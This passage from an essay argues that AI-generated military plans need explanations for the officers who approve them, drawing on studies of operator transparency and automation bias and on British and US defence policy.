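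This is a serious argument, and it would be perverse to insist on an explanation if that meant more people would die. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest, however, that a less efficient algorithm may sometimes be preferable if it is closer to how people are supposed to make decisions. How much efficiency to give up probably depends on how strong the evidence is that the unexplained plan is better.

Judging a surprising move is fairly easy in Go because the rules are complete, both sides agree on what counts as winning, and the program can play millions of games. In a military plan, a surprising recommendation may be brilliant, or it may exploit a gap in the model. If nobody has listed the clinic, for example, striking the radar looks like a clever way to save four hours without harming civilians.

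A good overall record does not settle which it is. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 970 are sound and 30 faulty:

| | Sound | Faulty | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsurprising | 920 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Surprising | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| All | 970 | 30 | 3% |

With these invented numbers, the software is right 97% of the time, but a third of its surprising plans are faulty. A commander who trusts a surprising plan because of the 97% figure overlooks this. Testers could help by measuring the error rate for surprising plans separately, but she would still not know whether the plan in front of her was faulty.

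The plan in the tank example also has an intelligible reason, which Simpson gives in a couple of sentences, but the software failed to show it. If the plan listed "no enemy infantry in the town" as an assumption, the commander could send a drone to check. Some plans will be much harder to explain because they beat thousands of alternatives by small margins, and it may be impossible to explain briefly why one of them is the best. Software with an explicit model can still list what such a plan relies on and whom it is expected to harm, and can readily show, for example, that the plan cuts off a clinic.

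Simpson himself points out that a surprising plan usually shifts risk from some people to others. He insists that autonomous weapons must expose non-combatants to less risk than they would face without those weapons, and to as little as technology allows. An institution can check the average risk in advance, but only the people handling a particular plan can check who bears the risk under that plan.

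### Experiments with operators

Explanations can help approvers only if people are able to use them. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this with participants who acted as an operator managing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of information about the agent's reasoning in each block.

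The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. These errors are a good stand-in for those of an incomplete planning model. Anyone who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants performed better as they received more information about the agent. They also trusted it more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response times did not increase.

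That is encouraging, since earlier research had found that better performance came with more work and slower responses. But when an agent is wrong three times out of eight, people are constantly reminded to check. If 3% of plans were faulty, an officer who reviewed ten a week would see a faulty one about every three weeks, and might well have stopped looking for faults by then.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne have worked on similar questions with Australian defence funding. They based explanations intended for military commanders on theories of how people understand complex situations. The university's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people who allocated resources with the help of a planning agent performed better, and trusted the agent more, when they received explanations. The work led to a three-year project on maritime intelligence.

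How people receive the information matters too. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations that people had to step through in a fixed order with ones they could request as needed. In a simulation with several vehicles, requesting information led to more trust, and performance stayed the same or improved. When information is given only on request, the risk for a commander is that nobody requests the item about the clinic.

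A related experiment tested whether people can repair a plan when the planning model lacks something. Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, gave six drone surveillance tasks to 24 participants from backgrounds such as defence science and government, over half of whom had a qualification in computer science. Each participant saw a planner's proposal on a map, then an intelligence update that the planner could not take into account. In one task, fog covered two squares where a drone was supposed to photograph a moving target. The planning model did not represent fog, so participants could not just tell the planner to avoid it.

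Participants instead described in ordinary language what the drones should do, and the researchers turned their answers into PDDL constraints. The new plans had a 10% higher expected return than the originals ($p < 0.05$). People without access to the planner's code can therefore improve on an incomplete model. However, the participants had no time limit and were told the fact missing from the model, whereas the officer approving the radar strike first has to find out about the substation.

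Singh and colleagues also noticed that participants increasingly described what the plan should achieve rather than how the drones should proceed. The resulting plans were less like what the participants had expected, which could make an operator distrust a planner that had done what they asked.

Explanations may also need to include priorities. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found that participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included what the agent valued, and that explanations with only one factor were too short. However, the fact that people prefer an explanation does not show that it improves their decisions.

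### Automation bias

Trust in software is useful only when it is warranted. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as a critical problem for work with AI in fields such as medicine and law. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce the errors that came from relying too much on the software, and sometimes increased them, although one might expect explanations to help by exposing bad advice. People did finish faster, however, and their decisions were often more accurate.

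Results from medicine suggest how both can be true. In an experiment with 220 physicians, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports, doctors read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. "Local" explanations highlighted the part of the image that mattered, while "global" ones showed similar images from other cases. The doctors' average accuracy was:

| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
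|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations made doctors quicker to trust the AI, whether or not it was right. When the advice was wrong, doctors were wrong about three times out of four with either kind of explanation, and slightly more often with local ones. But if the AI were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 86% with local explanations and 79% with global ones, so a hospital looking only at the average would choose local explanations.

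The cases where the software is wrong matter most for ethical scrutiny. An explanation that makes officers faster and more accurate on ordinary plans could still leave them just as likely to approve a strike that cuts off a clinic.

Other evidence, however, suggests that explanations reduce automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which radiologists read cases that researchers had manipulated. Among the least experienced, automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when they could see heatmaps of what the AI had relied on. The most experienced started at 30.0% and, even with the heatmaps, still made a biased decision in about one case in six.

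The difference may depend on how easily people can check an explanation. A radiologist can compare a heatmap with the X-ray on the same screen. An officer who reads "the clinic keeps its power" can compare it with the planning model, but not with the town. People are also less likely to check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. This favours short, specific statements that an officer can verify with a phone call, such as "assumes that the clinic has a working generator".

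Some people will see the warning and defer to the software anyway. Displaying the clinic helps an officer who would not have looked for it, but does little for one who assumes the software must have taken it into account.

The participants in these experiments were role-players, people with defence or government backgrounds, and doctors. None of the experiments studied officers who had to decide whether to approve an attack while superiors waited and civilians were at risk. Such officers might be more careful than the participants because the stakes are real, or less careful because they are tired and have many more plans to read. The evidence supports the claim that people can use explanations to make better decisions, but the evidence that they will use them to catch the software's mistakes is much weaker.

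### Testing, training and limits on use

Since approvers can also rely on other grounds for trust, it helps to compare what each could tell them about the radar strike:

| Ground for trust | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | how often similar plans work | the connection between this radar and this clinic |
| Training | where the software tends to go wrong | harm unlike anything in the exercises |
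| Limits on use | that the plan avoids a forbidden kind of strike | harm that nobody thought to forbid |
| Explanation | that the strike cuts off the clinic, if the model includes it | anything missing from the model |

Testing gives the clearest figures for reliability. If software produces 300 sound plans in a row, its testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its plans are faulty. That holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones, and an enemy will try to create situations that the tests didn't cover. Simpson notes that opponents adapt during a war, so even after good results in training, a commander still has to decide whether to trust the software. Wartime experience is a poor substitute for testing because the force sees the results of only the plan it carries out, so a successful strike doesn't show how the road option would have gone.

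Wood would emphasise training. Gaetjens and colleagues agree that operators and commanders need to know how AI systems reach their recommendations and when to trust them. They would also train designers, who should know when their military colleagues will be held responsible for the software's decisions. A designer who knows that an operator could be tried for a strike has a reason to give that operator a way to refuse it.

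Limits on use that are set in advance need no explanation when a plan is approved. A commander could, for example, forbid any strike on equipment that shares a power supply with a hospital or clinic. This is probably the safest option when decisions are made too fast for anyone to read an explanation, as with Simpson's 1,000 drones. But someone has to foresee the harm to set the limit, and a strict limit will sometimes rule out the only evacuation that can succeed.

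These grounds work better together. Engineers can use explanations during testing to find out that a model has no entry for clinics, which would benefit even operators who never see an explanation. Of the four, however, only an explanation can show an approver what a particular plan will do to a particular town. When the planning model contains that information and there is time to read it, it is hard to justify approving the plan without reading it.

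### British and American policy

British policy comes closer to requiring an explanation than American policy does. The defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means to make this possible. An AI-generated plan is an output, so the policy covers it. But "appropriately" leaves open whether a commander has to understand why the plan includes a strike, or only how reliable the software is.

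The main U.S. rules are in a Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023. It calls for technology that the relevant personnel can explain and audit, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Because the directive applies to weapon systems, it largely excludes software that only proposes courses of action to a staff, even if the staff then orders the proposed strike. The boundaries are also in dispute. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

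Neither policy requires an explanation of each plan before approval. A government that wanted such a rule would have to deal with Wood's check box. It could have the approver write down the most serious harm they are accepting and the best alternative they are rejecting. For the evacuation, the entry might read "clinic loses power; road plan rejected because it takes four hours longer". An officer could not write this without looking at the side effects and at least one other plan, unless the software filled it in for them.
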